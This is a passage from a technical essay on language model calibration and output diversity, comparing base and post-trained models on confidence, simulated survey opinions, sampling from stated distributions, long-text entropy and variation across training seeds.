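Comparisons of base models with their instruction-tuned versions nearly all point to post-training as the source of overconfidence. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, separated the effect of the training from that of the chat format. They gave six pairs of models multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, and ran each instruction-tuned model both with and without the markers that set out a conversation. The expected calibration errors were:

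| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned, plain prompt | Instruction-tuned, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

On average, the training added 13 points of error and the chat format about 3 more.

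Base models are also better calibrated than their post-trained versions on open questions. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *BaseCal*, found this on TriviaQA in three families of models. They also tested the copies of Olmo 2 released after each stage of post-training, and every one was less well calibrated than the base model. When they had the base version of Llama 3.1 8B score answers written by the instruction-tuned version, the calibration error fell from 0.17 to 0.03 on TriviaQA. It fell only from 0.45 to 0.25 on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, so the base model's probabilities were still far from reliable there as a guide to another model's answers.

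Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, tested one Llama 3.1 8B lineage on 22,267 factual questions at successive stages of post-training. Among confident answers, meaning those whose tokens had an average probability of at least 95%, about 4% were wrong in the base model, 8% after supervised fine-tuning (further prediction training on example dialogues), 12% after preference training and 13% after reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers. The upward trend is more trustworthy than the exact percentages, because averaging over tokens overstates the probability of a whole answer and the paper's counts of confident errors for another base model range from 63 to 186 across experiments.

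Reinforcement learning is likely to cause overconfidence. Suppose one answer has a 70% chance of being right and another has 30%. A model that gives each answer in that proportion is right 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), while a model that always gives the first is right 70% of the time. If training rewards only right answers, it will push the model towards certainty. Kalai and colleagues point out that most benchmarks also reward guessing, because they give "I don't know" no more credit than a wrong answer. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), reinforcement learning on mathematics raised the average confidence of Qwen3 8B, an already post-trained model, from about 0.88 to above 0.98.

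The effect of supervised fine-tuning on calibration is harder to explain, because fine-tuning uses the same loss as pretraining. Nakkiran and colleagues found that a fine-tuned version of Mistral 7B was much better calibrated than a version that had also had preference training. But *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (Huang, Lu and Zeng, 2025) found that fine-tuning alone made several model families overconfident on MMLU. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemma 2 2B on questions in 42 languages. Fine-tuning raised its calibration error from 0.05 to between 0.19 and 0.32, depending on the training data, while accuracy rose by only three to five points.

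These findings are compatible if prediction training calibrates a model only on material like its training text. For example, the instruction data in the multilingual test contained no Yoruba, and fine-tuning raised confidence but not accuracy on the Yoruba questions.

*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports the reverse situation. Supervised fine-tuning on examples of the same tasks as the test reduced the calibration error of an overconfident Qwen3 4B to 0.034, compared with 0.135 after further reinforcement learning on the same data. Similarity between training and test may not fully explain this, since *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* found that models were much better calibrated after supervised fine-tuning than after reinforcement learning, even on unfamiliar tasks.

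Base models are sometimes worse calibrated than their instruction-tuned versions. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tested models on sorting users' requests into categories without examples. Instruction tuning worsened calibration in five of eight pairs of base and tuned models and improved it in three. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B had a calibration error of 0.396, about six times its error on MMLU. The confidence measure was sensitive to the length of the category names, which may account for part of the error. The unfamiliar task may account for more of it, since the argument from training loss gives no reason to expect good calibration on prompts unlike the training text.

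The argument also doesn't cover confidence that a model states in words. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked base models to state their confidence as a percentage, the calibration error was between 0.17 and 0.52. A pure predictor asked how sure it is will write the kind of percentage that people write in that context, which carries no information about the model's own accuracy.

### Would a confident persona look like this?

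A default persona that was 80% sure of everything would be underconfident by 15 points on easy questions, where the model is right 95% of the time, and overconfident by 50 points on hard ones, where it is right 30% of the time. Base models don't show this pattern in their short answers, where their confidence rises and falls with their accuracy.

A subtler persona might add a constant amount to the confidence the evidence supports. Adding 0.5 to the log-odds would turn 50% into 62%, 70% into 79% and 90% into 94%, making the model overconfident in both trivia and mathematics. A shift of that size should have been visible in the experiments, though a shift of 0.1 would be easy to miss. A modest persona doesn't explain the underconfidence in mathematics any better, because the modesty would have to disappear whenever the model answered without reasoning.

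Post-trained models look more like what the persona account describes. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) found that instruction-tuned models asked for a confidence score mostly chose from a few high numbers, which did not correlate with accuracy. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models were, on average, 16 to 27 points more confident in an answer presented as the assistant's own than in the same answer presented as the user's. In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025), post-trained models' stated confidence also varied with role. It was too high for expert roles and too low for lay ones, while accuracy hardly changed.

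Some of the base model's information about its own accuracy seems to survive post-training. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found a direction for confidence in the activations of base models and used it to raise or lower the confidence that their instruction-tuned versions expressed. Post-training may therefore have changed how the models report confidence more than what they represent.

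The calibration results are good evidence that base models don't have a default level of confidence, but much weaker evidence against other default traits. A persona could be cheerful or left-wing and still be right on 70% of the trivia questions where its confidence is 70%. An agent with preferences about outcomes could also be calibrated on trivia, where it has nothing to gain from a distorted answer. Each prompt also included five worked examples that established what kind of text the model was continuing, so a persona that shows only in short, ambiguous prompts would have had little chance to appear.

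### Opinions have no correct answer

The theorem also applies to opinions, which nobody can mark right or wrong, because it compares the model's answer with the one that actually follows in the text, whether or not that answer is true. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore make an exception for TruthfulQA, a set of questions about popular misconceptions, which a faithful predictor will sometimes repeat. For opinions, the equivalent of a right answer is the reply of a speaker drawn at random from the text. A model is then calibrated if, on questions where it gives its leading answer a probability of 70%, 70% of speakers give that answer.

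The objection is stronger against the evidence, since all four question sets had correct answers. It is also stronger when models are compared with a survey, because pretraining never minimised the loss on survey responses. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) reports that a correction fitted to two sets of opinion data raised average agreement with a third from 78.7 to 83.5. If the models had been pretrained on survey responses, missing an improvement that transfers so easily would count against the conjecture about pretraining. But the improvement may only reflect target mismatch, and the models had apparently also been post-trained.

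A model could be perfectly calibrated in this sense and still make large errors about opinions, because the measure covers only the leading answer. If 60% of speakers hold one view, 25% a second and 15% a third, a model that gave these views 60%, 38% and 2% would still count as calibrated, even though it almost leaves out the smallest group.

Calibration is also an average over questions, so opposite errors can cancel. Suppose a model predicts 70% support for both a left-wing proposal that 50% of speakers support and a right-wing proposal that 90% support. Average support across the two is 70%, as the model predicts, but the model overstates support for the left-wing proposal and understates support for the right-wing one, each by 20 points. Detecting this lean requires checking the two kinds of proposal separately, which is the idea behind a correction test built on the same theorem. If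 a base model can easily tell left-wing proposals from right-wing ones, and both are common in its training text, the conjecture about pretraining implies that it should not have this lean relative to that text.

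## Loss of variety in simulated opinions

Apart from any lean, simulated opinions can lose variety within groups or between them. For a yes-or-no question, one can separate the two kinds of variety exactly. Take $G$ groups of equal size, let $p_g$ be the share of group $g$ that agrees, and let $\bar p$ be the average share. Then

$$\bar p(1-\bar p) = \underbrace{\frac{1}{G}\sum_g p_g(1-p_g)}_{\text{within groups}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{G}\sum_g (p_g-\bar p)^2}_{\text{between groups}}.$$

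Suppose 90% of one party and 60% of another party of the same size support a policy. The total variance is 0.1875, of which 0.165 lies within the parties and 0.0225 between them. Even with a gap of 30 points, party accounts for only 12% of the variation, and disagreement among people in the same party accounts for the rest.

Simulated respondents often lack this disagreement. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026), two simulated people of the same sex, age, education and region gave the same pair of answers 46% to 47% of the time, while two real people did so 4% to 8% of the time. The simulated answers in *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) were close to the average answers of people with given characteristics, but only weakly matched the answers of individuals.

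### Group differences in base and post-trained models

Grief-Albert and colleagues compared three base models with their post-trained counterparts on the 59 Pew questions. Each model simulated Americans in general and six groups: Democrats, Republicans, very liberal people, very conservative people, high-income people and Protestants. For the base models, the prompt was an interview transcript in which the participant had just said, for example, "I am a Democrat". The models wrote 100 free-text replies to each question. A judge model sorted the replies, and about 80% of those from base models were usable.

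The team measured the distance between the answers of each pair of groups, for people and for each model. The table shows how well each model's ranking of the 15 distances correlated with the human ranking, and how large its distances were on average, with 1 as the human level.

| Model | Rank correlation, base | Rank correlation, post-trained | Size of differences, base | Size of differences, post-trained |
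|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.69 | 2.24 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.68 | 0.35 | 0.66 | 2.01 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 2.06 |

The contrast in size is more convincing than the contrast in ranking. The fifteen distances are not independent, because they come from only six groups, and for the largest pair of models the two correlations are almost the same. A distance also has no direction, so a model that swapped the opinions of liberals and conservatives could still rank the distances correctly.

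The figure of about 70% probably understates the shrinkage. Each simulated distribution comes from about 80 usable replies per question, and two samples of that size from the same distribution would differ by about 0.1 through chance alone. This inflates the base models' distances, especially between similar groups such as Democrats and very liberal people. It has less effect on the post-trained models' distances because their replies varied so little.

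The prompts may explain part of the doubling in post-trained models. Those models had to produce the response "that a person with the following attribute would give", which encourages a typical answer, whereas the base models only had to continue an interview.

The base models' weakness is the accuracy of their distributions. On total variation distance, they beat a uniform guess in only 11 of 21 comparisons, and the post-trained models beat it in none. All three base models did better than the guess for Democrats and very liberal people but worse for Republicans and very conservative people. Much of this apparent liberal lean comes from the baseline. Real Republicans divide more evenly over the options, so a uniform guess is only 0.25 away from their answers, compared with 0.325 for Democrats. The base models' errors were 0.24 to 0.26 for Democrats and 0.28 to 0.30 for Republicans. Their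 errors for very liberal and very conservative people differed by less than 0.02.

### Why shrinkage alone cannot decide

Several causes would shrink group differences by the same amount. The following derivation is an illustration, not a model that anyone has fitted to these data. Suppose that a share $\lambda$ of every group's simulated answers comes from some common distribution $c$, and the rest from the group's true distribution $p_g$. The simulated distribution is then

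$$q_g = (1-\lambda)\,p_g + \lambda c,$$

and the difference between any two groups $g$ and $h$ is

$$q_g - q_h = (1-\lambda)(p_g - p_h).$$

The common distribution has cancelled out, so the differences shrink by the factor $1-\lambda$ whatever $c$ is. Take the two parties again, with 90% and 60% support, and let $\lambda$ be 0.3:

| Common distribution | Support in $c$ | First party | Second party | Gap | Average |
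|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled average | 75% | 85.5% | 64.5% | 21 points | 75% |
| Uniform guess | 50% | 78% | 57% | 21 points | 67.5% |
| Fixed opinion | 95% | 91.5% | 70.5% | 21 points | 81% |

The gap is 21 points each time, but the levels differ, so the value towards which the answers are pulled is informative. A model that sometimes mistakes one kind of speaker for another would be expected to pull answers towards the pooled average, as in the earlier pooling example. A pull towards 50% suggests a model that spreads probability too evenly or partly ignores the question. A default persona that supports the policy and makes up 30% of every voice would pull both parties towards 95%.

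The uniform guess also makes opinion within each party more divided than it really is, while the fixed opinion makes it less divided. But a persona with no firm view on the policy would have much the same effect as the uniform guess, so a single question can't identify a persona.

With perfect data, two groups would be enough to solve for both unknowns. In the last row, $\lambda = 1 - 21/30 = 0.3$ and $c = (70.5 - 0.7 \times 60)/0.3 = 95\%$. But if each figure comes from 80 replies, the gap has a standard error of about six points, which gives $\lambda$ a standard error of 0.2. Researchers therefore have to estimate $\lambda$ and $c$ over many items. They also have to assume that $\lambda$ is fairly stable, because if it can vary freely across groups and questions, the formula will fit almost any data.

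The value of $c$ will vary between questions, but it matters whether the estimates stay near an even split, follow the pooled average, or fit the opinions of one recognisable person. The true shares should come from the training text, because otherwise target mismatch can look like a pull towards somebody's opinion.

A rough calculation suggests that a common pull explains only part of the error in the Pew experiment. Under the formula, the distance between a group's simulated and true answers is $\lambda$ times the distance between $c$ and the true answers. A uniform guess was 0.27 away from the human answers on average, so a 30% pull towards it would produce an error of only 0.08. The base models' errors averaged 0.25 to 0.27. For a 30% pull to produce errors that large, $c$ would have to be more than 0.8 away from the human answers, which means the two would barely overlap. Sampling noise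 and a somewhat larger $\lambda$ would account for some of the difference, but the models must also have made errors that moved all groups' answers without bringing the groups closer together. Mistakes by the judge model, the age of the survey and an unrepresentative corpus could each have contributed.

Effects can also shrink outside opinion polls. Weeber and colleagues asked people and models to play a landlord and rate, on a five-point scale, how likely they would be to invite an applicant to a viewing. People rated trans women 0.21 points lower than men. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B showed no difference, and nearly all the other effects were also zero. The 70B base model rated trans women 0.18 points lower than men, but the base version of Mistral 7B rated them 0.17 points higher. Pulling all ratings toward the same value can shrink an effect to zero but can't reverse it, so the Mistral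 result may instead be due to the corpus or to the many replies that the researchers had to discard as invalid.

### Drawing from a stated distribution

In surveys it is hard to know which distribution a base model should match. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) avoided this problem in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* by stating the distribution in the prompt, for example A with a probability of 70% and B with 30%. They drew 200 separate answers for each of five target distributions from three base models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and from their instruction-tuned versions. The base models first saw three worked examples, so that a failure to follow instructions would not look like a failure to sample.

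The base models missed the targets by an average total variation distance of about 0.2. They did fairly well on the 70/30 target, with errors of 0.03 to 0.15, but all of them failed on the two uneven five-way targets. The first gave the options 50%, 20%, 10%, 10% and 10%, and the models' errors were 0.30 to 0.36, no better than the 0.30 of a uniform guess. The second put 40% at each end of the scale and nothing in the middle, and the errors were 0.30 to 0.37, slightly better than the 0.40 of a uniform guess.

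The base version of Llama 3.1 8B did have some of the information, since its errors on these two targets fell from 0.30 and 0.33 to 0.11 and 0.17 when it wrote 20 draws in a single list. The model can adjust each draw in a list to the earlier ones, so its probabilities don't have to be right at the first attempt, as they do for a single draw. Ordinary text seldom states a distribution and then reports one draw from it, so errors on single draws would add very little to the training loss.

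Base models also err in opposite directions. Averaged over the five targets, a perfect sampler would give the most likely answer a probability of 46%. The base version of OLMo 2 7B gave its top answer 40%, which is too even, while the base version of Qwen2.5 7B gave its top answer 59%, which is too concentrated. Approximation error can cause either distortion. If a base model does well with a coin flip and badly with five options, the same weakness could distort its answers to survey questions, most of which have more than two options.

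### Variety lost in post-training

The instruction-tuned versions did much worse on the stated distributions, with average errors of 0.34 to 0.54. In the OLMo 2 family, the error grew at every stage, from 0.24 in the base model to 0.32 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.41 after preference training and 0.44 after reinforcement learning. Extra training alone does not explain the increase. Qwen2.5-Coder, a base model pretrained further on trillions of tokens of code and other text without instructions, had an error of 0.17, compared with 0.20 for the original base model and 0.54 for its instruction-tuned version.

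Jang and colleagues also tested the effect of instruction tuning by taking the difference between the weights of the tuned and base versions of Qwen2.5 and adding increasing proportions of it to the base model. The error rose from 0.20 with none of the difference to 0.29 with half, 0.46 with all of it and 0.52 with 125%. They used the same base-style prompt throughout, so the chat format cannot explain the rise.

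The stage of post-training that removes the most variety depends on the data. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) compared several branches of post-training from one base model, Olmo 3 7B. They generated 16 outputs per prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the outputs differed in meaning. Fine-tuning one branch on reasoning by two other language models removed 62% of the base model's variety. Another branch, fine-tuned on data from more sources, lost 38% during fine-tuning and a further 23 percentage points during preference training. Both ended with a little over a third of the original variety. Models that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning kept 93%.

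Some of this loss is an improvement, because a model that makes fewer mistakes gives fewer different answers. On one set of programming problems, only 38% of the lost variety was among correct solutions. A reduction in mistakes cannot justify the loss of variety in contested opinions, however, and on a set of prompts about values the first branch lost 78% of its variety.

Survey simulations show the same drop. In *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, Ziaei (2026) gave models short descriptions of real World Values Survey respondents from 12 countries and had them predict each person's answers. Ziaei then calculated the ratio of the standard deviation of the predictions within each country to that of the real answers. The ratio was 1.22 for the base version of Llama 3.1 70B, so the simulated respondents varied more than the real ones. Supervised fine-tuning reduced it to 0.59, and later training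 stages barely changed it. The base model's ratio was the same for Western and other countries, but fine-tuning reduced it to 0.81 for Western countries and 0.43 for the others.

Much of the variety in the base model's predictions must have been error. Ziaei took each model's most likely answer, so the spread came from differences between the descriptions, not from random sampling. According to Ziaei, the best possible predictor of single answers would have had a ratio of only about 0.31, because the descriptions leave so much about a person unknown. The base model's predictions varied about four times as much, yet they were right 50.3% of the time, less often than if it had always given each question's most common answer (52.6%).

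*Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) reports that in three post-trained models, the gap between simulated Democrats and Republicans was 1.4 to 2.2 times the human gap, while the spread within each party was 41% to 91% of the human spread. Two common remedies, raising the temperature and adding life stories, made the simulated people less uniform, but mainly by making each of them less consistent. On one model, the agreement between a simulated person's answers to the same question on two occasions fell to between 33% and 59% of the human level. Differences between real people persist over time, so a base model's variety should be tested for the same persistence, since random answers would also make a simulated population look diverse.

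### One character or lower entropy

Grief-Albert and colleagues suggest an explanation for the collapse based on the persona selection model. In their account, post-training narrows the network's many possible speakers to one, the Assistant. When asked for a Republican's opinion, the network simulates the Assistant simulating a Republican, so the replies can be no more varied than one character's idea of Republicans. A base model simulates the Republican directly. The researchers leave open a simpler explanation, that post-training lowers the entropy of the output without involving a persona.

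Lower entropy alone could produce both symptoms seen in post-trained models. Suppose 60% of one group and 40% of another agree with a statement, and post-training squares each probability and rescales. The figures become 69% and 31%, so each group is more united and the gap between them grows from 20 points to 38, close to the doubling in the Pew experiment. When both groups are on the same side, however, the gap can shrink. If 90% and 80% agree, the figures become 99% and 94%, and the gap falls from ten points to five. An Assistant that relied on stereotypes might exaggerate the difference in both cases, so analysing the two kinds of question separately would help distinguish the explanations.

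Reinforcement learning provides a way to lower entropy without a persona. Developers often reward a model for good outputs while penalising departures from the starting model $\pi_0$. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) includes a derivation of the best policy under this objective,

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\,e^{R(y \mid x)/\beta},$$

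where $R$ is the reward and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. Suppose the starting model splits 60/40 between two answers, the more common one earns 0.5 more reward, and $\beta$ is 0.25. The odds are multiplied by $e^2$, or about 7.4, and the split becomes 92/8. Without the penalty, the best policy would always give the better-rewarded answer. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) accordingly locates the pressure to collapse in the reward objective itself, with the penalty only working against it.

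This formula has the same form as the earlier one for an agent whose preferences distort its predictions, except that the developers' reward replaces the model's preference. A distribution tilted in this way is therefore not, by itself, evidence that the model has preferences.

Rewards cannot be the whole cause, because supervised fine-tuning uses no reward and often removes the most variety. It has the same loss function as pretraining, but the text to predict comes from fewer writers. A network that accurately predicts text written by two language models will produce less varied output than one that accurately predicts the internet. The change in target distribution may be enough to explain the variety lost in this stage.

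Tests of the chat format fit the persona explanation fairly well. *The Price of Format* (2025) traced a loss of variety in instruction-tuned models to the template that marks out a conversation. In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026), fourteen models asked for a metaphor about time mostly called it a river or a weaver. Without the template, they also called it a mirror, an architect and a currency. The template may lead a model to simulate the Assistant, and removing it may allow the model to simulate other speakers. But post-training also uses this template, so a general loss of entropy would also be greatest when the template is present.

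The experiments with stated distributions are harder to explain by a character's opinions. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's post-trained models, for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it answered 42 in 78% of calls. When they ruled out 42, it answered 37 in 52% of calls. A persona could still be responsible if its main trait is to give one best answer to everything, but then the persona explanation predicts little that the entropy explanation does not. If the Assistant persona caused the loss of variety, training models to play other characters should reduce it, but in *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026), fine-tuning on personas narrowed the simulated population further.

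*SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) also suggests that lower entropy makes models match human answers less closely. It tested how well 13 pairs of base and instruction-tuned models matched human answers from 20 datasets, with a score of 100 for a perfect match and 0 for a uniform guess. Tuning raised the score by up to 40 points on questions where people largely agree, and lowered it where people are most divided. A statistical analysis attributed a gain of 6.5 points to the direct effect of tuning and a loss of 1.7 points to lower entropy. The sizes of these two effects are uncertain because the researchers read the base models' answers from token probabilities but asked the tuned models to state percentages.

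That difference in method matters because post-trained models describe opinions much better than they simulate them. In *Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026), the probabilities that three such models gave to the answer options had an average entropy of 0.17 to 0.51, compared with 0.77 for people. The percentages the models stated in words had an entropy of 0.83 to 0.87, slightly more even than the human answers. On the persona explanation, a helpful Assistant treats the request for percentages as a factual question and answers it well. The entropy explanation also fits these results, since a model that always writes the same reply can still report a spread of opinions in it, such as "60% agree, 40% disagree".

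If lower entropy fully explained the loss of variety, a higher temperature should restore it. Grief-Albert and colleagues still found the collapse when they sampled their post-trained models at a temperature of 1.5, but this does not refute the explanation, because the temperature needed can be much higher. On one of the stated 70/30 targets, GPT-4o's log-odds in favour of the leading answer were above 14, whereas a 70/30 split corresponds to 0.85. Reducing them to 0.85 would take a temperature of about 17, which would turn any longer reply into nonsense.

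## What persists with scale and across retraining

Some distortions appear in base models of every size, but they aren't necessarily signs of character, because some approximation errors are systematic and shrink very slowly with scale. Larger models have less approximation error overall, but a distortion that remains in them may still be an error of this kind. Similarly, if a lean returns whenever developers retrain the same network from scratch, it isn't an accident of one training run, but it could be either a systematic error or part of the model's character.

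### Long texts become too random

The best-studied error of this kind is the opposite of lost variety. When a base model writes a long passage at a temperature of 1, its text gradually becomes less predictable than human writing. The test for this is entropy calibration. With $p$ for the distribution of human text and $q$ for the model's, a model is entropy calibrated if

$$H(q) = H(p,q).$$

The left side is the entropy of the text the model generates, and the right side is its average loss on human text. In the earlier example, the text continued with "tea" 70% of the time and "coffee" 30%. A model that gives them 90% and 10% has an entropy of 0.33 and a loss of 0.76, so its output varies too little. A model that gives them 60% and 40% has an entropy of 0.67 and a loss of 0.63, so its output is slightly too random. The model that pooled two kinds of speaker has an entropy and a loss of 0.611,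 so this test would not detect its error either.

The idea comes from *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (Braverman, Chen and colleagues, 2019). In that paper, GPT-2's perplexity, roughly the number of equally plausible next words, was 23.7 on human text and 61.2 on its own long generations. Three other networks, two of them older recurrent designs, also had higher perplexity on their own text than on human text.

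The usual explanation is error accumulation. During training the model predicts each word from human text, but during generation it predicts from its own output, including any mistakes. An odd word makes the context less like the training text, so the next prediction is less certain and another odd word becomes more likely. Braverman and colleagues proved that high accuracy on single words doesn't rule this out. For a model with an average error of only 0.01 nats per token, their bound allows any level of entropy once a text is about 50 tokens long. This is a worst case, but they also showed that no tighter bound of this form is possible.

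Correcting the excess would lower the training loss, so it may seem strange that training leaves it in place. Suppose one raises the probability of every complete text to the power $1+\alpha$ and rescales. The loss then changes at the rate

$$\left.\frac{dL}{d\alpha}\right|_{\alpha=0} = H(p,q) - H(q).$$

If the entropy is higher than the loss, this slope is negative, and a small positive $\alpha$ would reduce both. The argument has the same form as the one that predicts calibrated short answers, but this adjustment is much harder to make because it requires summing over every possible text of that length. Lowering the temperature at each token is easy, but Cao, Valiant and Liang found that it raises the loss. They proved that a token-by-token correction can reduce the entropy without raising the loss if one can predict how random the text will become after each candidate token. However, their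 procedure is impractical because it needs a separate predictor for every candidate token at every position. The excess entropy is therefore compatible with the conjecture that pretraining makes every improvement that is easy to learn.

### Why more data helps so little

Cao's team used a deliberately simple model to estimate how fast this error should shrink. The training data consist of $m$ tokens, and the $i$-th most common token has probability

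$$p_i = \frac{Z}{i^{\alpha}},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. (This $\alpha$ is unrelated to the one in the previous formula.) Such power laws describe word frequencies well, and for ordinary prose the exponent is close to 1. The model generates tokens as often as it saw them in training. If it happens to produce a token that it saw only once, it derails, and the rest of the text has $C$ extra nats of entropy per token.

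Let $r$ be the chance of derailing at each token, and $C$ the entropy that derailing adds. While derailing is still unlikely, the average entropy after $t$ tokens is about $H_0 + rtC$, where $H_0$ is the entropy at the start. If $r$ is one in 2,000 and $C$ is 2 nats, then after 400 tokens about 18% of texts have derailed and the average entropy has risen by 0.36 nats.

The scaling depends on how $r$ changes with the amount of data. A token seen once among $m$ tokens has a generation probability of $1/m$. The expected count of the token with rank $i$ is $mZ/i^{\alpha}$, which falls to one at a rank of about $(mZ)^{1/\alpha}$. The number of tokens seen exactly once therefore grows in proportion to $m^{1/\alpha}$, and the chance of generating any of them is

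$$r \propto \frac{m^{1/\alpha}}{m} = m^{1/\alpha - 1}.$$

More data makes some rare tokens familiar but also introduces new rare ones. If $\alpha$ is 1.5, the exponent is −0.33, and a thousand times as much data makes derailing ten times less likely. If $\alpha$ is 1.11, the exponent is −0.10, and doubling the data reduces the chance by only 7%. A tenfold reduction would then require $10^{1/0.10}$ (10 billion) times as much data, so a corpus of a trillion tokens would have to grow to $10^{22}$ tokens.

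Real language models do far more than count tokens, and most must have seen every common English word more than once. Cao's team suggests that ideas and situations also follow power laws, so a larger corpus always contains new ones that appear only once.

### What happens in real models

The team then measured four families of base models, ranging from 410 million to 72 billion parameters. The models continued Wikipedia articles, short stories and solutions to programming problems for up to 1,024 tokens. The researchers subtracted each model's average loss on human text from the average entropy of its generated text, and fitted a power law relating this gap to model size.

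| Type of text | Power-law exponent of the data | Predicted scaling exponent | Fitted, Llama 2 and Pythia | Fitted, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.92 | 0.09 | about 0 | about −0.13 |
| Stories | 1.11 | −0.10 | about 0 | about −0.13 |
| Code | 1.5 | −0.33 | about −0.2 | about −0.35 |

In the older families, larger models were as badly calibrated on prose as smaller ones. In the newer families, error falls with parameter count with an exponent of −0.13, so the largest Qwen2.5, which has 144 times as many parameters as the smallest, would still have about half its error. Cao's team suspects that the newer families do better because their developers finish pretraining on cleaner and less varied text, but most of those developers have not published the details.

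The agreement with the theory is encouraging but loose. The theory is about the amount of data, but the fits are to model size, and all the Pythia models were trained on the same data. The positive prediction for Wikipedia should not be taken literally, because probabilities over an unlimited vocabulary can sum to one only if the power-law exponent is above 1. Three types of text are also too few to establish a relationship. Still, the theory correctly predicted that the error would shrink faster for code than for prose, and a default persona would give no reason to expect this difference.

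An approximation error can therefore survive a hundredfold increase in model size almost intact. LeBrun's experiment on rare sentences supports this, since the error levelled off as the data grew. A distortion that comes from character can also shrink with scale. If a default persona takes over when the model is unsure who is speaking, it should fade as larger models become better at recognising speakers. And if large base models agree with users more than small ones do, they may just have learned more accurately that like-minded people talk to each other. The rate at which a distortion shrinks is more informative than whether it shrinks, but only if a theory has predicted the rate in advance.

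Excess entropy also makes lost variety harder to study. In a long simulated interview, a base model's respondents could differ partly because some have become incoherent. In the samples that Cao's team published, the most random text was gibberish, while the least random was repetitive or copied from the training data. People who generate long texts usually prevent gibberish by lowering the temperature or discarding unlikely tokens, but this leaves too little variety. Instruction tuning has a similar effect, and in the largest models it reduced entropy below the loss.

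### Separating seeds from measurement noise

Retraining a network on the same corpus with a new seed shows whether a lean is random. A single measurement of each trained model is not enough, because scores also vary with the wording of the prompts and the answers that happen to be sampled. If $Y$ is a measured score and $s$ the seed, the total variance splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_s\bigl(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid s]\bigr)}_{\text{between seeds}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_s\bigl[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid s)\bigr]}_{\text{within seeds}}.$$

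Suppose a researcher trains a model four times, each with a different seed, and measures each version's leftward lean twice, with different prompts. In percentage points, the results are 7 and 9 for the first seed, 10 and 12 for the second, 8 and 10 for the third, and 11 and 13 for the fourth. The seeds' averages are 8, 11, 9 and 12, so the variance between seeds is 2.5. Each measurement is one point away from its seed's average, so the variance within seeds is 1. The total variance is the sum of the two, 3.5.

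The systematic part of the lean is the overall average, and neither variance includes it. The average is 10 points with a standard error of about 0.9, so random error can't account for it. If the seeds' averages had been 10, −8, 7 and −9, the overall average would be zero, and anyone who had trained only the first model would have reported a ten-point lean that was due to its seed.

But such an accident would not rule out a persona. Each training run might produce a different character. Leans would then vary from seed to seed, but each model's leans would be consistent across topics.

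### How much changes with the seed

Few groups can afford to pretrain a model many times, so most of the evidence comes from small models. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) covers 50 training runs of Pythia models, with ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Accuracy on standard test questions was similar across seeds, except for two of the largest models, whose loss had jumped suddenly during training.

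Individual answers were much less stable. The team measured agreement between seeds with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and found values of about 0.5. At that level, two models that spread their answers evenly over four options would give the same answer to about 62% of questions. Two models can therefore be equally accurate while getting different questions right.

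Models with nearly equal training losses can disagree in the same way. Kim and colleagues trained five models with 300 million parameters that differed in both their initial weights and the order of their data. The standard deviation of their losses was only 0.008 nats, and changing one of these two factors produced nearly as much variation as changing both. Yet, as we saw earlier, averaging the predictions of such models removes about a quarter of a nat of random error, because the models make errors of about the same size in different places.

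*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) measures the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predictions of Pythia models trained with different seeds. The models first became more alike as they learned how common each word is. When they began to use context, between about 256 and 2,000 training steps, they quickly grew apart, although their loss kept falling. After that, the larger models slowly became more alike again, while the smallest ended about as far apart as they had started.

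By the end of training, the models agreed well on common words and on function words such as "the" and "of". They agreed much less on nouns, verbs and adjectives, and they disagreed more on rare words than at the start. Opinions depend mostly on content words, so random error may affect them more than an average over all words suggests. However, these models are tiny by current standards, and agreement tended to increase with model size.

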